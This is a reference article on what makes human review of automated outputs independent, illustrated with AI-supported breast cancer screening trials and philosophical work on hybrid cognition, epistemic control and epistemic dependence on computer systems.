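# Independent human checks on automated outputs

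## What counts as an independent human check

An independent human check is an examination of a computer's result by a person whose view of the case does not simply come from the computer. In many assessments now made by hospitals, banks, courts and social media companies, software produces an output, such as a score, a label, a recommendation, an alert or the absence of one, and a person approves it, corrects it or answers for it. Engineers and lawyers call this a human-in-the-loop system, and the person whose job is to catch the software's mistakes is the reviewer. The term doesn't specify what the reviewer sees, when the reviewer sees it, or what he or she has the power to change, but whether the reviewer catches mistakes depends on these details.

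Breast cancer screening illustrates these details well because it usually becomes clear within a few years whether a woman had cancer. In the example used from here on, a computer places a woman's mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) in a risk category, and a radiologist is responsible for the result, which is either an all-clear or a recall for further tests. A similar real trial is MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and only one read the rest, although European guidelines recommend two readers for every examination.

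*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports final results for about 106,000 women. Cancers found between screening rounds numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI software and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with the software caught 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The study's results are for software and radiologists working together, so they don't measure how much the radiologists' checking contributed.

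### Where the person sits

Human judgement can enter before the output, beside it, after it or above it.

Before the software produces an output, people choose the images it learns from, label them, and set the thresholds that turn a score into an action. They see large collections of past cases but never the woman whose mammogram arrives next year, and they can change only the general rule. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe this preparation for PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites. The training labels came from radiologists' reports, annotated findings and biopsies, and radiologists had drawn outlines on more than 200,000 images.

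Thresholds matter just as much, and a threshold that suits one setting may not suit another. The MASAI software's scale should have put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 2,875 of 39,996 women (about 7%) in the trial's first analysis scored 10 and so got a second reader. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that separate thresholds for different makes of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, says that whoever sets a threshold has "counterfactual influence" because a different choice could have changed the output. Even a fully automated system contains human judgement in this sense, but that judgement is about a class of cases and cannot catch a mistake about an individual woman.

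A radiologist can check the software's output by reading the same image separately. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on this arrangement at six German sites. Two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the software's scores, and the software served as a third reader. If any of the three suspected cancer, the case went to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists first saw the software's results. A radiologist reading separately can add cases to the meeting's list but cannot remove those the software has flagged. Ten of the 115 cancers were found only through the software. The meeting also had to review more cases, 2,264 instead of the 1,403 that the two radiologists alone would have sent.

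A reviewer who checks after the output sees both the case and the software's answer, and can approve or override that answer. Radiologists in the MASAI trial worked this way. They saw the score in their worklist and on the monitor, and read the images without the software's marks. For scores of 8 and above, they then read the images again with any marks on suspicious spots. They could recall or clear a woman whatever her score. Lång and colleagues showed the score early on purpose, to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected it to make radiologists slower to recall women at low risk and quicker to recall women at high risk.

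PRAIM used a different order for its most suspicious cases. The radiologist first read the images without an alert. A "safety net" warning appeared only if the radiologist judged them unsuspicious. It marked the suspected region, and the radiologist then kept or changed the decision. The warning appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 refusals were right, since that depends on whether cancers appear later.

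A human monitor watches rates and trends across many results, usually over weeks or months, and can move a threshold, order retraining or switch the software off. The MASAI team tracked the overall recall rate because a fall below the clinic's earlier level of 2.1% could have meant that readers were missing cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial deployment of Google's mammography software at 12 sites in the British National Health Service found a shift in the data that required a new threshold, which no single mammogram would have revealed. But a monitor who spots such a shift in March doesn't help a woman who was wrongly cleared in January unless someone rechecks her images. Policy documents describe a person who takes part in every decision as "in" the loop, and one who monitors the system's overall operation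 as "on" the loop.

### Three kinds of independence

The screening studies use "independent" freely, and it can mean at least three things. The distinctions below are this reference's working terms, not settled vocabulary.

*Independence of judgement* means that the reviewer judges the case without being influenced by the system's output. *Independence of evidence* means that the reviewer has information about the case that the system neither produced nor selected. *Independence of errors* means that the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong than when it is right. Anyone can more or less establish the first two by looking at how the work is organised. Establishing the third requires comparing the reviewer's errors with the system's over many cases where the true answers are known.

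Suppose the software cuts one region out of every mammogram, healthy or not, and the radiologist gives an opinion on that region before seeing any score. The judgement is independent, because the radiologist has had no hint of the software's verdict, but the evidence still depends on the software, which chose the region. If the tumour lies outside that region, even a careful radiologist will miss it.

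In cervical screening, for example, *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* describes an imaging system that picks 22 fields of view from each slide for a cytologist, a specialist in examining cells. If all 22 look normal, the cytologist completes the diagnosis. The cytologist examines the rest of the slide only if something in those fields looks abnormal, so if the system misses every abnormal area, no one does the full review that could catch the error.

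The MASAI radiologists, by contrast, knew the score before they read, so it could influence their judgement, but they had the whole image and sometimes information the software lacked. They recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of them because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. The software analysed only the images. Laboratory studies can easily lose this kind of evidence. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists re-read 758 old mammograms with and without software. The hospital's original readers had known about earlier biopsies and reported symptoms, but the readers in the experiment did not. When they could see the software's verdict, their balance of missed cancers and false alarms moved towards the software's. That is good evidence that the software influenced their judgement,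 but readers who also know about a lump might keep to their own judgement more often.

A workflow can also shield a reviewer's judgement from one automated output but not another. In PRAIM, the software withheld its warning until the radiologist had decided, but the worklist showed a "normal" tag from the start on examinations the software rated as clearly unsuspicious. A radiologist who opened an untagged examination therefore already knew that the software had not rated it as clearly unsuspicious.

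Errors can coincide even when judgement and evidence are both independent. Two readers who never confer, each with the full image, will both miss a tumour that the X-ray does not show. For tumours that do show, the results from Lehnen and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, because the software and the radiologists seemed to miss different kinds of cancer. The software missed 13 cancers that a radiologist found, four of them triple-negative, an aggressive type. The radiologists missed 10 that the software found, nine of them invasive cancers of a less aggressive type. These numbers are small. A more serious problem is that the count of 115 includes only cancers that at least one of the three readers flagged, so it leaves out any cancer that all three missed, which is the case that matters for shared error.

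In principle, a human checker's errors can be independent of the software's even when nothing else about the check is. In the same study, the software gave its top score to some mammograms only because of calcifications (small calcium deposits) that it rated as moderately suspicious, and none of these turned out to be cancer. A radiologist who had learned this pattern could see the score first, look only at the marked spot, and still be right where the software was wrong.

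A reviewer who has none of the three kinds may still have good reason to accept the software's output, a condition philosophers call epistemic dependence. Such a reviewer's agreement adds little evidence that the output is correct.

### Checks, signatures, appeals and audits

A check is an examination of a particular output in which the reviewer could have reached a different result. The reviewer needs some information about the case, time to use it and the authority to change the result. A signature records that a person takes responsibility, but they may have signed without examining anything, which lawyers call rubber-stamping. European regulators ask for oversight that is more than a token gesture. In *What makes a good human in the loop?*, from the trade publication IT Brew, information systems professor Aron Lindberg calls putting a person at the end of a very automated process a bit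 "pro forma". He argues that to validate an output, the reviewer needs information from the system and tools for inspecting how it arrived at the result.

A radiologist who checks independently and one who simply approves the software's output can look identical from outside, because even an independent radiologist will nearly always agree with accurate software. Disagreement is better evidence of independence. Radiologists in the MASAI trial were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. The software put 490 examinations in that group, and the radiologists recalled 189 of the women, of whom 136 had cancer. Some of the other 301 decisions may prove mistaken, but radiologists who reject three in five of the software's strongest alarms are plainly not just approving its output.

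After a decision is made, the person it affects can appeal. Laux gives the example of the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2022, it restored a post that Meta, which owns both platforms, had removed using a partly automated system. Appeals work when people can tell that something has gone wrong. Someone whose post is deleted can see that it is gone, but a woman wrongly given the all-clear has no reason to complain until she falls ill, so an appeal procedure would not catch the worst screening errors in time.

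An audit measures how well people and software perform across a body of decisions. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* describes an Israeli unit where software sorts mammograms into four risk groups and a national programme audits the readings centrally. The audits began before the unit adopted the software, so the researchers could compare the software's first year with the three years before it. An audit can show that a unit misses too many cancers without showing whether a particular all-clear was correct.

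Laux calls audits and appeals "second-degree" oversight, which corrects decisions, as opposed to "first-degree" oversight, which helps to make them. Auditors are often called "independent" in another sense, meaning that they have no stake in the result. Laux warns that auditors who hope for repeat business from AI companies may go easy on them. An auditor with no such interest may still see only the records that the system kept.

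### What institutions want from a human check

Institutions ask for human review because they want someone to correct errors, a person who can answer for the decision, and public trust in the result. A single arrangement rarely serves all three purposes equally well.

PRAIM illustrates why a service might keep a human reader for accountability even if the reader corrects few errors. In the group where at least one radiologist used the software, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations it had tagged as normal and found 20 cancers among them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in screening without the software, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in screening without the software. The study was observational, and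 at least one reader could see the tag, so the 20 cancers are not a measure of how many an uninfluenced reader would have found. Still, if correcting errors were the only aim, a service might reasonably spend those reading hours elsewhere. But a hospital that must be able to name the doctor responsible for each all-clear has a reason to keep the reader. Lång and colleagues similarly say that the radiologist's final say in MASAI was partly a practical way to meet medical and legal requirements.

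Laux notes that some aircraft manufacturers let the automated flight system override the pilot because they regard human error as the greater danger, so the pilot is still in the cockpit but doesn't have final authority.

Trust is the easiest of the three to obtain without the others. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop. Because the person's presence is what reassures them, a signature can do so as readily as a check. This reassurance can also do harm, since a woman who believes that a radiologist has looked closely at her mammogram may wait longer to see a doctor about a lump. If automation bias (following an automated cue against the available evidence) has made the reading a formality, she is relying on the software alone.

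## Humans and computers as one cognitive system

A check normally involves one party that produces a result and another that examines it. This division is less clear when a radiologist reads a mammogram with a computer's score already on the monitor. Some philosophers hold that a person and a computer working this closely are better described as a single system. On that view, the radiologist's approval might be the last step in producing the assessment rather than an independent check on it. Philip Brey developed an influential version of this idea in *The Epistemology and Ontology of Human-Computer Interaction* (2005).

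### Brey's hybrid systems

Brey starts from the psychologist Donald Norman's notion of a cognitive artifact, a device designed to "maintain, display, or operate upon information" so as to represent something. A thermometer is a cognitive artifact because it is designed to tell people the temperature, whereas a hammer left out as a reminder of an unfinished job is not, because nobody designed it for that purpose. Most cognitive artifacts help a person remember, classify or search, but the person still does the work. Someone using a book of animal tracks, for instance, still has to identify the track. Brey argues that computers are unusual because, once programmed, they can classify, search and solve problems on their own.

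An artifact can extend a human faculty in three ways. It can replace the faculty, as a car replaces the legs for transport. It can supplement the faculty by doing more of the same work, as clothing helps the skin keep the body warm. Or it can enhance the faculty by working with it, as a telescope and an eye form a unit that can see what neither could see alone.

Brey finds three relations between computers and human thought: replacement, supplementation and enhancement. A computer that replaced human thinking would produce plans and solutions without anyone's intervention, which in 2005 he believed nobody had fully achieved. A computer that supplements human thinking takes over tedious or error-prone parts of a larger task, such as long calculations, while a person sets the goals. A computer that enhances it is a tool that a person handles directly, and the task then depends on the person,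 the computer and the information passing between them.

Brey's example is a spelling checker. The program finds possible misspellings and proposes corrections without the writer's help, but the writer decides whether each proposal is valid. Brey therefore doesn't sharply distinguish supplementing from enhancing, because even a tool that enhances does some processing alone, and one that supplements still needs a competent operator.

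Brey's scheme fits cancer screening well, though he doesn't discuss it. Software that acts as a separate third reader supplements the radiologists' reading. Software that shows a radiologist a score and marks suspicious spots comes closer to enhancing it. If a clinic sent out all-clears based on the software alone, the software would have replaced the radiologist for those women.

Brey took the idea that thinking can happen partly outside the head from two sources. One is distributed cognition, an approach that Edwin Hutchins and his colleagues developed at the University of California, San Diego, in the late 1980s. Cognitive scientists had traditionally studied the individual mind, but Hutchins's group studied any system whose components contribute to a cognitive task, such as a cockpit with its pilots, the bridge of a ship, or a person with a calculator. *How systemic cognition enables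 epistemic engineering* points out that such systems can lack a single point of control. People bringing a ship into port combine observations, instruments and beliefs, and the resulting knowledge doesn't originate in any one of them.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that when something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it were done in the head, it is part of the thinking. A person and an external object that act on each other form a "coupled system", which Clark and Chalmers regard as "a cognitive system in its own right".

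Brey largely agrees, but he thinks this notion of coupling counts too many things as cognitive systems. Someone who only looks at a knife on a table does not form a coupled system with it, because they have done nothing to it. But if they move it an inch to see it better, then on Brey's reading of Clark and Chalmers, the person and the knife become a cognitive system whose task is to observe the knife. Brey objects that the knife is still only the thing observed. He calls this a weakly coupled system and doesn't count it as a cognitive system. In a strongly coupled system, the object carries or processes information. The same knife carries information when someone who knows it is seven inches long uses it to measure the table.

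A *hybrid cognitive system* is stronger still. Unlike a knife used as a ruler, a computer can carry out part of the task alone and can even be programmed to prompt the person for information. Brey says that when the person and computer work together closely enough, they are best regarded as one unit in which "two semi-autonomous information-processing systems cooperate". The word "semi-autonomous" matters a great deal for checking, but Brey says little about how much autonomy it implies.

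### Keeping control of delegated work

Scientists face a similar problem when they outsource parts of their research to computers. *More-than-human science* explains how the late philosopher Paul Humphreys distinguished this "hybrid scenario" from an "automated scenario", in which computers take over science completely. Human review has a place only in the hybrid scenario, and Humphreys doubted that this place was secure.

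His reason is that the hybrid scenario depends on translation, according to the reconstruction in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026). Scientists put the relevant parts of the computer's procedures and results into the terms of their own discipline, and can then judge them by its standards. With machine learning, the translation may fail because the software constructs internal representations that people may be unable to interpret. This is a form of epistemic opacity, in which someone cannot know all the steps that matter to whether a result is justified.

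Ratti accepts that being in the loop isn't enough for control, since a person can be there without understanding the system or being able to influence it. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who were concerned with moral responsibility, proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" over autonomous systems such as weapons. Ratti adapts these conditions to knowledge and calls the result *epistemic control*.

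The tracking condition requires that a procedure or instrument be responsive to standards the relevant scientists accept, and that those scientists be able to establish this. The tracing condition requires that at least one scientist be able to follow, in the terms of the discipline, how the result came about. Ratti illustrates both with the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory method for copying DNA. Biologists meet the tracking condition by ensuring that every step conforms to current benchmarks, and the tracing condition if one of them can explain how the final result arose. Control increases as the conditions are more fully met. Control doesn't guarantee success, because a procedure that is easy to follow may still be a bad one, but it makes the fault easier to spot.

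A neural network may sort medical images into "cancer" and "non-cancer" by picking up non-medical information that someone accidentally encoded in them. Tracking fails in this case because the network's answers aren't responsive to anything a radiologist would accept as a sign of cancer, even though its accuracy on the data may be high.

Ratti thinks that Humphreys was nevertheless too pessimistic, partly because opacity matters for some goals and not for others. In cancer genomics, the best-performing models are too large for biologists to turn into an explanation of how genes and proteins interact to produce a tumour. Biologists who want that explanation have lost control, but those who want to sort tumours into molecular classes can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measures. Because these measures come from outside the model, biologists can use them to check its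 classes even though the model remains opaque.

Ratti also argues that a machine learning system consists of much more than its internal representations. People define the problem, select the data and decide what counts as good performance. For example, they must weigh precision (the share of positive calls that are right) against recall (the share of real positives that the system finds), depending on how serious each kind of mistake would be. They may also have to choose between representative data and clean data, since records from an underserved area can make a data set more representative but leave it full of gaps.

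Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) make a similar reply in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, responding to Humphreys's remark that computational methods push people "away from the center of the epistemological enterprise". Their main example comes from neuroscience. To predict a person's brain activity as they look at a picture, researchers themselves used to choose features of the picture, such as its brightness or colours. Many now feed the picture to a deep neural network and use its internal activity as the predictor, which is more accurate but much harder to interpret. Critics have compared this to predicting the time on an analogue clock from a digital one, which doesn't explain how either clock works.

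The researchers still choose the pictures, the network, its training data and the recording conditions. Styger and colleagues conclude that displacement comes in degrees, and they describe people and software as partners. They also claim that scientists cannot outsource the creation, testing and interpretation of machine learning results to machine learning itself. Their examples show people doing this work but do not establish that software couldn't do it. They acknowledge that researchers often depend on models trained by other organisations, and that it is close to impossible for them to study every source of bias in those models.

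Both replies are persuasive about science as a whole, but they are less useful to someone who must check a single result. Most of the control they describe, like the choice of a threshold, comes before the output and cannot catch a mistake in an individual case. According to Ratti, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that some of the people involved meet their conditions. Ratti doesn't say so, but this seems to mean that a system could be under meaningful human control even if the person reviewing its outputs controls very little.

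Ratti concludes that control can only be partial. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted explanations, but machine learning is much better at prediction and classification, so using it draws them towards those goals and their standards. They then judge the tool partly by standards they adopted because of it. A human reviewer can inherit this problem without noticing. If a radiology department comes to judge readings by how well they match later results for the kinds of cancer its software finds well, a radiologist who applies that standard conscientiously will still give too little weight to other kinds of cancer.

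### Who holds the expertise

If a person and a computer form one system, perhaps that system is what knows the answer. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that when a person successfully appropriates a highly accurate AI system, a *hybrid epistemic agent* emerges that can be both an expert and an authority. They deny that the AI system alone is an expert on whose predictions people have a duty to rely, because they think expertise requires a relation to understanding, and intellectual abilities, that AI systems don't have. They build on distributed cognition and an account of the intellectual virtues of groups, and conclude that questions about trusting AI are properly questions about trusting the hybrid.

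A radiologist who accepts every score has presumably not "successfully" appropriated the software, so pairing a person with an accurate program is not enough to create an expert.

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that the analogy between AI and human experts is meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. They also suggest that something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert. If they are right, a reviewer may sometimes have good reason to defer to the software, but a reviewer who defers has not checked the output.

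Tomczyk (2021), in *Knower at Risk*, denies that a human and an artifact together can be a subject of knowledge. Her first argument is that a knower can earn credit for being right and blame for being wrong, and only a reflective system can bear that responsibility. Such a system must be able to assess whether its beliefs are rational, recognise them as its own, and choose freely in view of the consequences. In her view, a human can do this but a human and a device together cannot, so the credit and blame stay with the human.

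Defenders of the hybrid agent might answer that the pair can reflect because it contains a person who can. Tomczyk could reasonably reply that this credits the pair with something only one member does. The disagreement is partly about whether an ability of one part also counts as an ability of the whole group or system, and facts about screening or software seem unlikely to settle it.

Her second argument adapts one by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. The physical processes that make thinking possible have locations, which may include a device outside the body. Agency is a higher-level property with no location in space. So even if the physical basis of someone's thinking extends into a computer, it doesn't follow that the agent, or knower, does too. The argument leaves open how much the device influences what the person believes.

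Tomczyk concedes that when a person and an artifact continuously shape each other, it may be impossible to tell whether a belief came from the person's own abilities or from the artificial process. She is thinking of drugs and brain implants, but a radiologist who has seen an automated system's high score may have a milder form of the same problem and be unable to say whether a faint shadow would have looked suspicious without the score. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, by Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, treats the AI-extended person as a hybrid, coupled system, but also acknowledges that such technology can undermine a person's autonomy and reduce their responsibility.

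Tomczyk says that when someone reads a sum off a calculator, nobody has added the numbers, because no adding took place for which anyone could take credit. Someone who takes Modafinil, a drug that improves concentration, and then does the sum mentally has added them. In both cases a person chose the method. By the same reasoning, a radiologist who reads off an automated score and signs has not read the mammogram, but may still be responsible for the result. So even if Tomczyk is right that the human always remains responsible, this doesn't show that a human exercised any judgement.

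### How much autonomy a check needs

None of these philosophers applies their account to the review of individual outputs, so this paragraph draws an inference from their views. If a radiologist and software form a hybrid system in Brey's sense, and that system produces the assessment, then the radiologist's approval is part of how the system reached its result and cannot also be an outside check on it. If the pair is the expert, as Ferrario and colleagues hold, a second opinion has to come from someone outside the pair. Adding another radiologist may not be enough if both use the same software, because the two pairs then share a member.

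Brey's description of the two parts as semi-autonomous suggests that one part can still check the other, as a co-pilot can check a pilot, provided that it has its own way to find out the answer. The writer with the spelling checker can reject a bad correction because he or she learned to spell at school, not from the program. The writer is a much weaker check on errors the program misses. If the writer types "form" instead of "from" and the program doesn't flag it, a writer who looks only at flagged words will leave the mistake in.

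Knowing that a human and a computer form one cognitive system tells us little about whether the human can check the computer's output independently. *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, a commentary, disputes the philosopher Richard Heersmink's view that an extended system has agency only when its user has integrated the artifact so densely that it becomes transparent in use. The commentary argues that loosely organised systems are also cognitive systems, and that in complex cases it is meaningless to ask how far humans and artifacts are integrated. That may be right about what a cognitive system is, but the degree to which one part depends on the other is what matters for a check.

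Brey uses "autonomy" to mean a general capacity to process information without help from the other part of the system. An experienced radiologist has this capacity even when she only glances at the computer's score and signs. But an independent check requires her to use it, by forming a view of the mammogram from something other than the computer's output.

The idea of the extended mind helps to show when that autonomy has been lost. Clark and Chalmers's best-known case is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps the address of a museum in his notebook. They treat the notebook as part of his memory because he always carries it, can consult it easily, and automatically endorses what he finds there, having accepted the information when he wrote it down. Tomczyk likewise lists uncritical use among the conditions for a person and an artifact to form one system. If that is correct, a reviewer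 who has merged with the software in this sense no longer checks each output before accepting it. Brey's hybrid system leaves more room for checking, since it requires close cooperation but not automatic belief.

Tomczyk recommends vigilance when people adopt such tools, and she thinks that the better they understand a tool, the safer they are from manipulation. She also says that someone who has consciously accepted a tool as reliable no longer needs to control it constantly. This is sensible for a notebook or a pair of glasses, which would be little help to someone who constantly doubted them. A reviewer's position is different because the hospital employs them to notice when a generally reliable tool is wrong.

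*Generative midtended cognition* (2024) argues that working with text-generating software is closer to social cognition than to the classic cases of extended cognition, though not equivalent to either. If so, a reviewer might treat the software somewhat like a colleague they can disagree with. But the paper also treats the software's interventions as a constitutive part of the person's own intentional creative process. A doctor who accepts suggested phrases while writing up a case may form an opinion as the text develops, and so never have a separate opinion to compare with a finished output.

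A reviewer can share a screen, an image and even a score with the software and still provide an independent check, provided that he or she has another way to detect the particular error and uses it. The radiologists in the Swedish trial who knew about a woman's lump could use that knowledge to question a falsely low score. When a woman has no symptoms and the software leaves the part of the image containing her tumour unmarked, the radiologist can catch the error only by searching that part as carefully as he or she would without the software.

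## Why reviewers depend on the systems they review

A radiologist can search a whole mammogram herself and find a tumour that the software missed. Many reviewers have no such independent way to check a system's output. Suppose a hospital's software predicts that a patient who looks well will have a heart attack within five years. The doctor who must approve the prediction can't confirm it from the patient's records, and she can't follow the calculation. She can only judge whether the software is trustworthy, the same judgment people make whenever they rely on an expert.

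### When deferring is rational

The philosopher John Hardwig analysed this kind of reliance in his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*. In his formula, quoted in Rooksby's *How to be a responsible slave* (2009), A "has good reason to believe that B has good reason to believe that p", where B is the expert and p is some claim. A doesn't have B's reasons and couldn't judge them. Hardwig used himself as an example. He accepted Einstein's theory of relativity on the word of physicists and couldn't have assessed it himself.

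To defer in this way, A needs evidence about B, such as B's training or record of being right. Given that evidence, it would be irrational for A to prefer his own untutored opinion. Koskinen (2023) explains in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that Hardwig later argued much of science works like this. In many research teams, no member could vouch for the whole result. Either only the team knows the result, or each member knows it even though trust in colleagues replaces part of the justification.

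The formula also applies when B is a computer. A doctor may have good reason to believe that the software predicts heart attacks well, but no way to assess a particular prediction. But the formula applies to the reviewer just as it does to everyone else. A patient who accepts the prediction because the software is usually right is reasoning soundly, and so is the doctor who approves it for the same reason, but neither has looked for a mistake.

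### Van den Hoven's epistemic niche

In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven uses the term "epistemic empowerment" for the way computers let people do work they otherwise couldn't. He worries that users may come to depend on their machines so heavily that they can no longer think for themselves about the right thing to do or account to others for what they did.

He set out the argument in a chapter published in 1998. It concerns expert information systems, which store information for people who make decisions and sometimes advise them how to act. Pilots and air traffic controllers work with such systems. In Rooksby's summary, four conditions together make a workplace an artificial "epistemic niche":

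- *Inscrutability*: nobody can monitor what all the computers in the system are doing, because they lack access or because there is too much to follow.
- *Pressure*: the user must decide, has very little time, and can't get expert help from outside the niche.
- *Error*: the system may contain mistakes. Its designers may have described the world wrongly, it may break down in unusual conditions, it may have bugs that no feasible amount of testing would find, and connecting it to other systems may make it behave in ways nobody predicted.
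- *Opacity*: because of the other three conditions, the user can't question the system as people question human experts to find out whether they are reliable.

A user is "epistemically enslaved" to a system if she is epistemically dependent on it in Hardwig's sense and narrowly embedded in a niche that includes it.

Van den Hoven concludes that such a user isn't morally responsible for a disaster she causes by acting on the system's errors. He argues that she lacks intellectual autonomy because she doesn't know why the claims she accepts are true. As a result, she can't decide for herself what to do or fully justify her actions to others. Both abilities are part of moral autonomy, which he thinks people need to be responsible.

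He also holds that the user has no choice about what she believes, because people cannot freely choose their beliefs and her training has taught her to regard the system's picture of the world as accurate. When the screen shows that a runway is clear, she simply believes it.

If being unable to check a system fully excused its user, nobody might be responsible when the two cause a disaster together. Van den Hoven tries to avoid this by placing the user's responsibility earlier. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that many philosophers think ignorance excuses people only if it doesn't result from negligence. A controller who can't check the screen during an emergency could still have asked weeks earlier whether anyone had tested it.

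He calls this earlier duty *meta-task responsibility*. Anyone with a task is obliged to make sure that conditions allow it to be done, and done without harm. For a radiologist who reads mammograms, this would include making sure that the worklist leaves enough time for each one and that somebody has tested the software on the clinic's own machines. If she has neglected this, her enslavement to the software when she makes a mistake is at best a partial excuse.

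### What Rooksby's objections leave standing

In one of van den Hoven's cases, an inaccurate computer record led French police officers to wrongly believe that a car was stolen, and they shot and killed its driver. They could not check the record while they watched the car, so they fit his description of enslaved users fairly well.

Rooksby is willing to grant that the officers were enslaved as far as the theft was concerned, but she denies that this excuses the shooting. She uses a test from the philosopher Ronald Milo, under which ignorance is a valid excuse if the person couldn't have avoided the act, given the ignorance, and couldn't reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance. The officers may meet the second condition, but they don't meet the first. The computer record listed the car as stolen but didn't recommend any action. If the officers had less deadly options, as Rooksby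 assumes, they could have avoided killing the driver even while believing the record.

This is convincing about the police, but it helps less with reviewers who can only approve or reject. A radiologist who accepts an output that a mammogram is normal has little left to decide, because accepting it nearly amounts to clearing the woman. Where a reviewer does have discretion, its value for checking depends on what it lets her find out. Officers who only held their fire would have spared the driver but left the false record in place. Stopping the car and asking for its papers would also have given them evidence from outside the database.

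Rooksby also argues that epistemic enslavement is too common to have such drastic effects. People rely on mechanics, on the makers of power tools and on their own glasses without being able to assess any of them. They usually can't cross-examine the expert, and they can't tell whether the expert has made a mistake. She thinks the opacity condition adds nothing to the other three, so enslavement amounts to ordinary epistemic dependence plus pressure. If that removed responsibility, people would be responsible for much less than we normally think. She also doesn't think it matters much that the expert is a machine, since a faulty power tool raises the same difficulty about whom to blame.

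This seems right as an argument about responsibility. But a hospital expects its reviewer to catch the software's mistakes, and she can't do that if she depends on the software. A car owner's dependence on a mechanic doesn't cause the same problem, because nobody expects the owner to catch the mechanic's mistakes.

Rooksby's most important objection is that users don't have to believe what the system tells them. Even if people can't choose their beliefs at will, that doesn't mean a screen can force a belief on them, any more than a petrol gauge can. She borrows the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between *believing* a claim, which is feeling that it is true, and *accepting* it, which is deciding to use it as a premise in reasoning and action, whether or not it feels true. A controller may see a plane heading for a runway while her system reports that the runway is clear. She may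 believe her eyes and still rationally accept the report, because the system is usually far more reliable than she is. After a crash, her defence would be that deferring to the system was reasonable, not that she had no choice.

The example shows that the controller kept her intellectual autonomy, but it also shows why she may fail as a check on the system. She had independent evidence and formed a correct belief from it, yet she still deferred to the false report. Her eyesight and reasoning were sound, but she didn't have time to weigh what she saw against the system's record, and without that time, trusting the system was the better choice.

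Finally, Rooksby criticises meta-task responsibility, which makes some sense for a person who works alone. Her example is a man who has to feed his dog, so he must keep Saturday free and find out which bus goes to the butcher. Even he can only take reasonable steps to make sure that the shop has meat. In an organisation, the duty would require each employee to make sure that the computers work and that everyone she relies on, senior or junior, is doing their job properly. Rooksby argues that these duties belong to the group as a whole, which can then assign them to particular people.

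A reviewer also has two practical reasons to depend on the system. An ordinary employee can't find bugs that specialists miss, and if she hires a specialist, she can't assess the specialist's report. She also may not know whether a wrong entry came from the software or from a person who typed it in, so a junior employee could be responsible for detecting her own managers' falsehoods.

So van den Hoven is wrong to claim that enslaved users must believe the system and that they bear no responsibility, but his description of the niche is still sound. A user who can't assess a claim, can't get help and has no time will usually do best to accept it, though whether anyone may blame her afterwards is a separate question. The idea of an earlier duty is also sound, provided that the duty falls mainly on the organisation. Rooksby recommends giving staff extra time for supervisory duties and more training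 on the system. She adds that few people spend their whole working day under pressure, so they can use quieter hours to notice and report oddities. Such reports can lead to repairs, but they come too late for the output that the employee accepted in a hurry.

### When a reviewer ought to comply

Van den Hoven has since returned to the niche with an argument that doesn't depend on forced belief. In a talk at the European Parliament, van den Hoven (2023, *AI and Ethics*) said that people can depend on AI systems for knowledge to the point where they can't overrule the system without taking a moral risk they can't justify at that moment. The person working with the system is then in effect one of its components.

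Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, apply this to hospitals. They ask when a clinician's reliance on machine learning counts as epistemic dependence, and argue that this dependence becomes harmful when the clinician's inability to assess an output on the spot morally obliges her to comply with it.

Suppose software warns a doctor that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient looks well to her, but the software has a good record of spotting sepsis before doctors do, and she can't tell what set off the warning. If she ignores it and the patient dies, she can only say that he looked well, as patients with early sepsis often do. If she treats him and the warning was false, she can point to the software's record. She has the authority to overrule the software,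 but she can't justify doing so.

Rooksby's two main objections don't apply to this version. The doctor may privately disbelieve the warning, so the difference between belief and acceptance doesn't help her. She also has the discretion that the police officers had, but can't use it responsibly. A hospital that lets its reviewers override an output may therefore have given them a power that a conscientious person would hardly ever use.

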